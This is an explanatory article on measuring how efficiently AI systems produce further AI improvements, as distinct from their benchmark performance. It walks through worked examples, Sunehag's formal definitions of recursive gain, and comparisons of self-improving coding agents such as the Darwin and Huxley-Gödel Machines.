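# Measuring how efficiently AI systems produce further AI improvements, separately from their performance

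## Performance, progress and the efficiency of producing progress

The improvement efficiency of an AI system is the amount of further AI improvement it can produce from a given quantity of labour, computation, money or time. Performance is how well the system does on a set of tasks. A language model that writes excellent code may still be of little help in building a better language model, and a weaker model may find more improvements per dollar.

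The difference matters because AI companies now use their own systems for a growing share of AI research. If those systems reduce the resources needed for each further improvement, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They could also do more of the work while each improvement takes more resources than the last. Performance scores could look the same in both cases. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice or capture its wider consequences.

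### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion". This classic argument infers the ability to improve AI from performance. The inference holds for Good's machine because it is better than people at everything, including machine design. Real systems are better at some things and worse at others, so the same inference needs evidence.

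Decades later, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a formal version in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite brings higher utility than leaving the code alone. The utility function penalizes computing time, including time spent searching for proofs, so it accounts for the computation used to find improvements. The design is theoretical, and Schmidhuber notes that a machine with finite resources cannot benefit from an improvement whose value it cannot prove within its time and memory.

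Many economic models treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured these separately across industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is the regular doubling of computer chip density, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The finding is disputed. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites, among other work, a critique by Alexey Guzey, who objects to using total factor productivity (the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain) as a measure of innovation. The chip figure does not depend on that measure.

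### A worked example

Chip density kept doubling while each doubling took more and more people. In AI, too, progress can continue while the efficiency of producing it falls, which is easiest to show with invented numbers.

Suppose two teams each work on an AI system, and both systems take the same test. Team A's system scores 70, up from 65 a month ago. Team B's system scores 50, up from 40 four months ago. Each team used 100 units of resources to improve its system. The score at one moment is the *performance level*, and the difference between the old score and the new one is the *gain*. Gain per unit of calendar time is the *pace of progress*, and gain per unit of resources is the *improvement efficiency*.

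| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance level | 70 | 50 |
| Gain | 5 points | 10 points |
| Pace of progress | 5 points a month | 2.5 points a month |
| Improvement efficiency | 0.05 points per unit | 0.10 points per unit |
| The same, turned round | 20 units per point | 10 units per point |

Team A performs better and is improving faster, but Team B gets twice as much improvement from each unit of resources. The pace of improvement is efficiency multiplied by the rate of resource use, and Team A is faster only because it uses 100 units a month, against Team B's 25.

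*Acceleration* is a rise in pace compared with an earlier period. Suppose Team A gained 3 points for 40 units the month before. Its progress has accelerated from 3 points a month to 5, but its efficiency has dropped from 0.075 points per unit to 0.05. A graph of its scores would show the acceleration but not the drop in efficiency. More generally, *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) says that progress can speed up in calendar time even while comparable improvements need more total work, provided that more contributors work in parallel or share what they have already found. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), more automation of AI research may be needed just to maintain the present pace of progress.

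The ranking depends on what a "unit" stands for, which has been vague so far. Suppose each team's 100 units are $100,000, with human work at $80 an hour and computation at $2 per processor-hour. Team A is small and runs many experiments, using 200 human hours and 42,000 processor-hours. Team B spends more time thinking and uses 1,000 human hours and 10,000 processor-hours.

| Gain per | Team A | Team B |
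|---|---|---|
| 100 human hours | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 1,000 processor-hours | 0.12 points | 1 point |
| $10,000 | 0.5 points | 1 point |

Team A is now the more efficient team per human hour. The ranking by money also depends on the price of computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, Team A's bill falls to $24,400 and Team B's only to $82,000. Team A then gains about 2 points per $10,000 against Team B's 1.2, although neither team has changed how it works. The choice of resource matters in practice because AI companies are moving work from people to machines. Sunehag notes that each improvement can take more machine computation but less human effort, which speeds up progress wherever human effort was the bottleneck. A claim that AI has made research "more efficient" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the resource.

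### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Team B's lead may also reflect an easier task, since the teams worked on different systems and going from 40 to 50 may be much easier than going from 65 to 70. The numbers don't show how Team B would have done with Team A's system.

A fair comparison therefore requires specifying four things. The *producer* is the AI system, or the team of people and AI systems, that makes the improvement. The *starting system* is the program or model that the producer has to improve. The *budget* limits the computation, money, human hours or attempts that the producer may use. The *evaluator* is the test or judge used to measure the gain. To compare two producers, an experimenter gives both the same starting system, budget and evaluator.

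The boundary of the producer is often the hardest of these to settle. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, modified its own problem-solving rules and was an early example of machine self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the program's practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Counting the program alone as the producer leaves out that labour. Modern language models raise the same difficulty, since they usually run inside a controlling program that writes prompts and checks answers. Sunehag includes the controller's work in the resources used if the controller belongs to the system under test, and treats its prompts as outside help if it does not. Either choice is legitimate if it is applied to both sides of the comparison.

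### Two measures of performance level

Studies of AI progress often report performance levels in one of two units. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single value means little by itself, but a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope over time means faster progress.

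The second unit is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long a skilled human needs. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner than a human would. The current version of the measure uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

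The slope of either measure shows the pace of progress, and a change in the slope shows acceleration or slowing. The original time-horizon paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. One of its main authors reported for METR (2026) that horizons grew about sixfold in the following nine months, equivalent to doubling every three and a half months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

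None of these figures includes costs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the ECI calculation uses only benchmark results, so it leaves out research staff and computing budgets. Those budgets have grown, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training computation of notable models has multiplied by 4.1 each year. Faster progress on the ECI can therefore occur while improvement efficiency rises, stays constant or falls.

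### Why cheaper training is not cheaper research

Algorithmic efficiency is a well-known measure that is easy to mistake for improvement efficiency. It measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *AI and efficiency* (OpenAI, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the fixed level. Training AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days of computation, where one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day. In 2019, EfficientNet reached the same accuracy with 0.069 teraflop/s-days, 44 times less.

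The two teams would call the factor of 44 a gain. Researchers produced it over seven years, and it doesn't account for their salaries or failed experiments. OpenAI states that the analysis counts the final training run of the finished model and leaves out the total cost of development. It adds that architecture searches, in which researchers try out many network designs, widen the gap between the two costs.

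If ten researchers need a year to halve the cost of training a model, and the next halving takes forty researchers a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles both times, but improvement efficiency, measured in halvings per researcher-year, falls to a quarter of what it was.

GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with around a fifth of the training computation, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This is a large difference between the finished models, but it doesn't show how much research each company paid for. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also argues that many of the measured gains in efficiency may come from the growth of computation itself, and less than people assume from a long series of new ideas.

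Still, cheaper training can let researchers run more experiments with the same money and time, an effect OpenAI likens to having more computation. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could plausibly raise improvement efficiency this way. Confirming that they do requires measuring the later improvements and what they cost, because ideas may have become harder to find in the meantime.

### Why a strong performer can be a poor improver

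Performing a task and improving the system that performs it require different skills. Sunehag illustrates this with chess endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Looking up a position during a game is one task. Constructing the table is another, and playing a lot of chess is an inefficient way to do it. Writing a better program for constructing tables is a third task, and this is the skill that makes improving the chess engine more efficient.

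In AI research, a model that completes longer tasks may not save its users proportionally more labour, because they also spend time prompting it, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work. One time-horizon researcher, writing for METR, expects that a model needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer and doubling the time horizon will not double the degree of automation.

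Depletion is another reason. People tend to find the easy improvements first, so the producer of a strong system may be working through what is left. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) borrows the economists' way of writing this down. Let A stand for the state of algorithms and E for the computation that goes into research on them. The speed at which A grows depends on E and on A^(1−β), where β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the two factors simply multiply, the percentage growth of A is proportional to E/A^β. With β equal to 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage improvement that the same research computation brings. A producer could be exactly as skilled as before and look half as efficient. (The model assumes that computation is the only input that limits research, which is a strong simplification.)

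A strong system may also show little gain because the test leaves it little room to improve, which is the evaluator's fault. Under Epoch AI's formula for the ECI, the expected score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, is 25% for a model at ECI 140, 72% at 150, about 99.4% at 170 and 99.9% at 180. A ten-point advance therefore adds 47 percentage points from 140 to 150 but only half a point from 170 to 180. The choice of benchmark matters even in the middle of the range. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty, has a flatter curve, so the step from 140 to 150 raises the expected score only from 39% to 59%. Dividing gain by cost on such a test may measure the shape of the curve rather than the system's efficiency.

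Performance and improvement efficiency can rise together. If the improvement consists of writing better software, for example, a better programmer has an advantage. How closely the two are linked is an empirical question. Work on self-modifying coding agents uses the term metaproductivity for an agent's potential to lead to good descendants, as distinct from its own benchmark score. Sunehag uses the term recursive gain for the case that would matter most, in which a successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed.

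## A formal definition of improvement efficiency

Gain per unit of resources is easy to calculate for two invented teams working on ordinary software. It is harder to define when an AI system improves itself, because the producer is also the starting system and changes with every round. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a mathematical definition for this case, building on a more general quantity he calls grasp. The proposal is theoretical, with small worked examples.

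### Grasp

A system's *grasp* of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach at each work budget, for a fixed amount of outside information. Work can be any use of resources that the experimenter counts consistently, such as executed instructions. Suppose two chess engines find the same strong move, one after examining a thousand positions and the other after a million. They perform equally well if they have enough time, but the first has the better grasp, while the second succeeds by what Sunehag calls *grind*.

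The same information gives the *least work* for a task, the smallest budget that reaches a chosen level. When the task is to improve an AI system, least work is the second form of improvement efficiency, the resources needed for a stated gain.

Outside information has to stay fixed because a hint can replace work. Suppose a system must find a secret string of ten binary digits and can only try candidates in order. It needs up to 1,024 tries. Each digit a user reveals, starting from the first, halves that maximum, so with three digits revealed the system needs at most 128 tries, even though it is no better at searching. In AI research the hint could be an engineer's remark about which part of the training code to change.

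Grasp does not always rank two systems. If one needs less work than the other to reach an easy level but more to reach a hard one, neither has the better grasp overall. Similarly, one producer may need less work than another to make small improvements but more to make large ones.

### Scoring an improvement against its producer

Suppose a system scores 60 on a test, its successor scores 69, and the target is 70. The successor will probably need less work to reach the target than the original system would, even if it is no better at making improvements. A fixed target score can therefore become easier to reach without a comparable further improvement becoming easier to make.

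Sunehag therefore scores each improvement relative to the system that produced it. The evaluator receives the proposed successor along with a copy of the producer as it was before the round began. A fixed outer program supplies this copy, so the producer can't make its result look better by choosing a weaker system for the comparison.

A round of improvement shows *positive recursive gain* if it meets two conditions. (The term has another use: in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) it means the effect of stronger AI research capability on later research productivity.)

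The first condition is causal and requires that the producer helped to make the successor. An experimenter can check this by changing a component of the producer and seeing whether the production of the successor changes. A component that the process merely copies into the successor does not count. Without this condition, a model could get credit for an improvement its engineers made.

The second condition concerns efficiency, and there are two ways to meet it. The successor may need strictly less work than its producer for the same gain:

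w(rₜ₊₁; q, λ) < w(rₜ; q, λ)

Here rₜ is the producer in round t, rₜ₊₁ is the successor it helped to make, q is the size of the gain, and λ is the maximum length of the outside input. The function w gives the least work needed for a gain of q within that input limit. The improvement task, the evaluator and the rule for counting work are the same on both sides, and both values of w must be finite. The inequality means the successor can improve on itself by q with less work than the producer would need to improve on itself by q.

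The other way is for the successor to achieve a larger gain than the producer could with the same budget and the same limits on outside input. Sunehag calls a chain of successors recursive improvement if every round meets both the causal condition and the efficiency condition.

His own positive example is a search index. A catalogue lists all sixteen four-digit binary words in arbitrary order, and a procedure has to find the word 0000. The procedure splits the list by the first digit, splits the group beginning with 0 by the second digit, and continues until it has isolated the word. It keeps both groups at every split, so a later search for 1000 can start from the group beginning with 1. The gain in each round is two more words that are quick to find, meaning within 37 instructions.

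| Round | Words quick to find afterwards | Instructions used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 735 |
| 2 | 4 | 598 |
| 3 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 8 | 484 |

If the experimenter undoes the first split from round 1, round 2 takes 735 instructions again. The whole reduction therefore comes from the index built in round 1.

The example shows that a system can satisfy the definition and show recursive gain without becoming a more skilful designer. The search program never changes. Each round takes fewer resources because the remaining groups are smaller and because the requests arrive in an order that suits the index. Conversely, a successor may be a better researcher than its producer and still fail the test, because its producer has already made the easy improvements. Sunehag's inequality tests whether the next step takes fewer resources than the last, whatever the reason. To isolate the successor's skill,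 an experimenter would have to give the successor and its producer the same starting systems to improve, as in a crossed experiment.

### Accumulated progress is not recursive gain

A system can also build on its earlier results for a long time without any recursive gain. Sunehag shows this with parity, whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones. The example has N tasks, and task n is to report the parity of the first n digits of a string.

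A system that starts over each time has to read n digits and report the answer on the nth task, which takes n + 1 units of work. For N = 10, the work per task rises from 2 to 11 units and totals N(N+3)/2 = 65. A system that keeps its previous answer and its place in the string only has to read the new digit and report, which takes 2 units per task, or 2N = 20 in total.

By the tenth task, the system that keeps its results needs only 2 units of work to reach an answer that would take 11 from scratch. This is called *cumulative deepening*, where each achievement is harder than the last from the original starting point, but earlier results keep it within reach. The tenth task still takes as much work as the second, though. Work per task falls only if the work saved by earlier results grows faster than the work needed to start from scratch, and here both grow by one unit each time.

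AI development could follow the same pattern, because each new model builds on code, data and methods that would take years to recreate. So a long record of achievements is weak evidence of recursive gain unless someone has also recorded the work behind each step.

The work needed for a fixed gain also can't keep falling indefinitely. If work comes in whole steps and every success takes at least one, a system that starts at w₀ steps can reduce its work at most w₀ − 1 times. Starting from 735 steps, that allows 734 reductions if each removes one step, but only nine if each halves the work. A longer chain of recursive gains, including open-ended improvement, requires a different size of gain, a different limit on outside input, or larger gains from the same budget.

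### When outcomes are random

Two runs of a language model on the same research problem can cost very different amounts, and one of them may fail. An average cost does not handle failure well, since a failed run never reaches the gain at any price. Sunehag uses the *reliable work budget* instead, the smallest budget within which the system reaches the gain with at least a chosen probability α. The inequality keeps its form:

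b(rₜ₊₁; q, λ, α) < b(rₜ; q, λ, α)

Here b is the reliable work budget, and α must be the same on both sides. Suppose each attempt by the producer succeeds with probability 10% and each attempt by the successor with probability 40%. The attempts are independent, require the same amount of work, and end with an exact check of the result. The producer needs a budget of 22 attempts to succeed with 90% probability, and the successor needs 5. At 99% they need 44 and 10. Comparing the producer's budget at 90% with the successor's at 99% would make the improvement look much smaller than it is.

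The reliable budget for several rounds is not the sum of the reliable budgets for each round. In another of his examples, each of two independent stages takes 1 unit of work with probability 90% and 11 units with probability 10%. The 90% budget for each stage is 1 unit, but both stages finish within 2 units only 81% of the time. The 90% budget for the pair is 12 units, although the pair takes 4 units on average. An experimenter who wants to know the reliable budget for a chain of improvements therefore has to measure the whole chain.

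### Human and machine work

Sunehag counts human and machine work separately because a new system can save researchers' time while using more computation. He defines one measure as the least human work needed for a given gain when machine work is capped, and another as the least machine work needed when human work is capped.

Suppose the old system needs 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 processor-hours for a certain gain. The new one needs 40 researcher-hours and 3,000 processor-hours for a comparable gain, and neither can produce it any other way. If both are capped at 3,000 processor-hours, the new system is more efficient in human work because it needs 40 researcher-hours instead of 100. If both are capped at 100 researcher-hours, it is less efficient in machine work because it needs 3,000 processor-hours instead of 1,000. The comparison also depends on the size of the cap, since the new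 system cannot produce the gain with only 1,000 processor-hours.

The effect on the pace of progress depends on which resource is the bottleneck. A run that needs h units of human work and m units of machine work takes at least the larger of h/θ_hum and m/θ_mach days, where θ_hum and θ_mach are the amounts of human and machine work available per day. If the team can supply 10 researcher-hours and 500 processor-hours a day, and the two kinds of work can overlap completely, the old system takes 10 days and the new one 6, even though the new one needs three times as much machine work. Machine work is now the bottleneck, so cutting human work further, from 40 hours to 20, would save no time.

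Working in parallel can also save time while increasing total effort. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published results for the benchmark SEC-Bench Pro, that four agents working together needed about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single agent to reach the same score. Sixteen agents needed about twice as many again. These figures come from a benchmark rather than AI research, but total effort can be counted the same way when a group of agents improves an AI system.

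### What an experimenter can estimate

Nobody can observe the least possible work, because a successful run gives only an upper bound on it. To show that the task needs as much work as that run used, an experimenter would have to show that no permitted input leads to success with less. Suppose the producer takes 400 processor-hours and the successor takes 300. Someone may later find a prompt that lets the producer succeed in 250, and the original comparison would then no longer support the inequality.

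Sunehag's reliable work budget can be measured if the experimenter uses a single fixed prompt instead of searching for the best possible input. The experimenter runs the producer and the successor many times with that prompt and the same tools, and records how often each reaches the gain at each budget. The result applies only to that prompt and those tools. The number of runs needed is a practical obstacle. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from about 68% to 99%, and twenty complete AI research projects would already be expensive.

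The system boundary also affects the result. AI companies buy training tasks and automated tests prepared by outside experts. If the boundary includes only the company, these purchases can reduce the human work counted for each improvement, even though the total including suppliers may be rising. Public code that existed before the study began is part of the initial conditions, so the resources spent writing it don't count unless the experimenter starts the history earlier. Moving the boundary between the producer's round and the successor's round can create an apparent recursive gain.

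The hardest choice is how to decide when two gains are "comparable". Sunehag's framework uses the common evaluator for this. For the search index, the result depends heavily on how gains are measured. Its rounds count as equal because each adds two quick words. In percentage terms, the second round doubles the number of quick words, the third adds 50% and the fourth adds 33%. The number of instructions needed for a gain of at least a third still falls, from 598 to 525 and then 484. But if the target is a doubling, only the second round reaches it, and the later systems look worse than their producers. The definition requires an advantage at only one common gain size, so a claim of recursive gain should include the scale and the size.

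Real AI systems have no agreed scale for this purpose. Similarly, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that studies of uplift (the change in people's speed or output when they work with AI) do not report capability improvements in a form that its model can readily use.

A practical alternative is to test whether something the system has learned helps it improve further. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes such a test for AI systems that act in the physical world. The experimenter lets an updated improver revise itself twice with the same budget, once with the knowledge it has acquired and once with that knowledge frozen. The revision made with the acquired knowledge must beat the one made with it frozen. It must also beat the improver that made it, so a revision that changes nothing cannot pass. Another control keeps the original improver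 while the rest of the system improves.

This test needs only actual runs at equal budgets, with no estimate of the least possible work. It is also less demanding than Sunehag's definition, because it compares an improver with a version of itself that cannot use what it has learned. A system could pass in every round even if each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

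## How the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a coding agent by its descendants

Researchers can compare many producers when coding agents edit their own code, because a single run can create dozens of agents. A coding agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, the program that supplies its prompts, tools and routine. In the experiments below, an agent modifies itself by rewriting its scaffold but keeps the same model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) steers this process by rating each agent on how well its descendants perform, whereas two earlier systems relied on the agent's own score.

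### Choosing parents by benchmark score

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) always let the best agent so far write the next version. Their agent, SICA, looks through the records of earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes it into its own code. The researchers choose the best agent by a weighted score that is half test results, a quarter low cost and a quarter speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's test score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked are solvable.

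Most of that gain came in the first nine rounds, which brought the best score to 47%. The last six rounds added only six points. The starting score was also lower than the underlying model would normally achieve, because each attempt had a five-minute limit. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to features that made the agent faster and cheaper.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept every working agent in an archive. Their program, the DGM, picks the next parent at random, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer children, so even poor performers are sometimes chosen. A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Scores fell from parent to child twice in the line leading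 to the best SWE-bench agent, so a rule that always picks the top scorer would have missed that agent.

Both systems favour high scorers as parents. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. This is more convincing for carrying out a change than for deciding what to change, because SWE-bench tasks describe the problem, while a self-modifying agent has to find one. Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get their agent to propose ideas that were both new and feasible, and a weak idea early in a run often led to more like it.

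One of the DGM control experiments, in which the original agent made every modification while the agents it modified kept changing, comes closer to testing the assumption. This version improved at first and then slowed, and the full DGM scored higher after the same 80 rounds. The modified agents therefore seem to have been better than the original at improving agents, at least per round. But the amount of computation varies between rounds. Some of the DGM's changes made agents attempt a task several times and choose the best result, which could also make each self-modification use more computation.

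### The mismatch between score and potential

Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption directly in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in October 2025). They ran SICA, the DGM and their own HGM on Polyglot and on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each run's family tree, they recorded the highest score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself, and correlated it with the number the method uses to choose parents. For SICA and the DGM, they took this number to be the agent's own benchmark score. For HGM, it is a pooled score for the agent's descendants. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of the pooled score, which would otherwise have included the result it was meant to predict.

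| Correlation with the best descendant's score | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests. A correlation of 0.285 means agents' own scores account for about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' scores, and 0.444 means about 20%. Wang and colleagues call this the *metaproductivity-performance mismatch*.

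Part of HGM's lead over the other methods may be due to the family tree its correlations come from. SICA and the DGM use the same predictor, the agent's own score, but have different correlations, so their figures must come from different trees, and HGM's come from a third. On the SWE-bench tasks, HGM's lead is also small without the weighting, at 0.512 against 0.444.

The best descendant's score also depends on when an agent appeared. Suppose four agents, each the child of the one before, score 40, 45, 50 and 55. The first three share the same best descendant, at 55, so their own scores cannot predict any difference in that measure. Their gains to that descendant are 15, 10 and 5 points, so the later agents look like worse improvers only because they had less of the run left. The effect is strongest for the initial agent, because every other agent descends from it and its own score is usually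 low. Some of the weak correlation would therefore appear even if high scorers were the most skilled at improving code.

### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a *clade* is a common ancestor together with all its descendants, and HGM takes the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

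CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all a′ in the clade of a at the end of the search

Here a is the agent, U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. The formula assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. The value depends on the search method and the remaining budget, since a clade with only one modification left has few chances to produce a strong descendant. Wang and colleagues also define a global version for the whole tree, because a modification in one branch can supply information useful in another, but they consider it too broad to use in practice.

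Nobody can observe the true CMP during a run, so HGM estimates it from the test results so far. It adds up the tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed, and divides by the number they have taken. Suppose an agent has passed 4 of 10 tests, its child 6 of 10 and its grandchild 24 of 30. The estimate is 34 out of 50, or 68%, whereas the average of the three scores is 60%. HGM gives more tests to agents that do well, so the best members of the clade count for more in the estimate. Pooling 50 tests also gives a steadier estimate than using only the agent's own 10.

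### How the search proceeds

At each step, HGM either expands the tree, by having an agent write a modified version of itself, or tests an existing agent on one more task. After N tests, it expands the tree if there are at most N^0.6 agents in it. The tree therefore has about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about 6 to 15.

HGM chooses the agent to expand by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance options that look good against options with little evidence. It draws a random number for each agent from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as tests accumulate:

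Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

HGM bases each agent's random draw on the passes and failures of its whole clade, then expands the agent with the highest draw. Suppose one clade has passed 3 of 5 tests and another 30 of 50, so both have a pass rate of 60%. The factor τ, which is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, starts at 1. At that point, the draws have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points for the first clade and 7 for the second. The clade with less evidence therefore gets more extreme draws, and HGM expands its agent when one of them is the highest. As the budget runs down, τ rises and the draws vary less, so HGM increasingly concentrates on the clades with the best results so far. With a quarter of the budget left, τ is 4 and the standard deviations are about half as large.

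HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only that agent's own passes and failures. SICA and the DGM always test a new agent right after creating it, so they can keep testing an agent that has failed its first nine tasks instead of testing more promising older agents. HGM can switch to another agent after a few failures. Separating expansion from evaluation also lets each processor start a new step as soon as it finishes the last one. When the budget runs out, HGM returns the agent with the best score, adjusted for the number of tests it was given.

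### The link to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues prove that access to the true CMP is enough to reproduce its decisions in a simplified setting, with four main assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on earlier tests.
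- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The full proof also assumes a finite, known budget and a machine that knows how its performance will be scored.

In this setting, the Gödel machine chooses either a parent or its child to be the next parent. It cannot go back to earlier agents, so its final agent must belong to the clade of the agent it keeps. Each agent's CMP is therefore the expected performance of the final agent if the machine keeps that agent. The machine does best by keeping the agent with the higher CMP, or the parent if the two are equal.

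The theorem gives no guarantee for HGM itself, which has only an estimate based on existing descendants. The theorem's assumptions also leave out much of what improvement efficiency is meant to measure. If every modification counts as one unit, an agent that needs an hour of computation for an edit is treated the same as one that needs a minute.

### Results and costs

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same initial agent, the same language models and a limit of 800 tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of Qwen3-Coder filled these roles. The initial agent scored 40% on SWE-bench and 20.3% on Polyglot. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total. The last column for each benchmark below shows the gain divided by the processor time.

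| Method | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Points per 100 CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours | Points per 100 CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | – | – | 25.4% | 572 | 0.9 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 1.1 | 27.1% | 2,385 | 0.3 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 3.2 | 30.5% | 347 | 2.9 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on the SWE-bench tasks after 360 tests, so it has no comparable time there.

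This comparison measures improvement efficiency with the whole search method as the producer. With the starting system, evaluator and number of tests fixed, HGM gained about three times as much as the DGM per CPU-hour on SWE-bench and ten times as much on Polyglot. However, people designed the search method, and it stays the same throughout a run. The result is therefore evidence that a better search finds improvements in fewer CPU-hours, but it does not show whether the agents themselves became more efficient improvers. Part of the saving in CPU-hours comes from keeping processors busy. The difference in SWE-bench scores is also small, at 34 solved tasks against 32.

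In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised a stronger initial agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improvement carried over to new tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same model.

### Does CMP isolate improvement efficiency?

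The level a clade reaches is different from the gain it makes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents A and B each have two descendants, every agent has taken 100 tests, and each modification cost $100.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 50 | 30 |
| Descendants' scores | 50 and 51 | 40 and 45 |
| Pooled score of the clade | 50.3 | 38.3 |
| Gain of the best descendant | 1 point | 15 points |
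| Gain per $100 | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |

HGM's estimate favours A. Choosing between only these two agents early in a run, HGM would pick B less than once in 500 draws. Yet B's clade has gained 15 times as much for the same money. A's clade scores high mainly because it inherited a high score. Excluding A and B themselves changes the pooled scores to 50.5 for A's clade and 42.5 for B's, so A still leads.

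CMP therefore does not isolate improvement efficiency. The Hyperagents study measures descendants' gain relative to the parent, which removes the performance they inherited. Even then, B's starting system may have been easier to improve.

CMP is still useful for choosing where to search, because the goal of the search is to find the best final agent. If no budget remains, A's clade is the right choice because it scores 51 and B's scores 45. But if ten more modifications would raise B's clade to 60 and A's only to 52, B has the higher true CMP. HGM's estimate could fail to reflect this, because it pools past scores without projecting how they will rise.

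### Giving the agent more evidence

HGM changes which agent writes the next modification, while *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence that the agent works from. In HGM, an agent bases each edit on the record of one attempt at one task, usually a failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can add a second record, either of the same agent's attempt at another task or of an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch.

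A second record can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose two failures could each come from any of ten parts of the scaffold, but only three parts are on both lists. If a single fault caused both failures, the agent has three parts to examine instead of ten.

Liu and colleagues compared MGM with HGM using the same initial agent and the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each method had 200 tests and 24 expansions.

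| Benchmark subset | Initial agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

Per expansion, HGM gained 0.2 points on SWE-bench and 1.1 on Polyglot, while MGM gained 0.4 and 1.8. The running times differed by less than 10%, and the average number of tokens per step was similar, so MGM was more efficient at this budget by any of these measures. A version of MGM without the comparison between branches reached only 74.6% on Polyglot, less than HGM, even though its agents could still compare their own attempts at different tasks. The study used few independent runs and subsets of about 60 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance.

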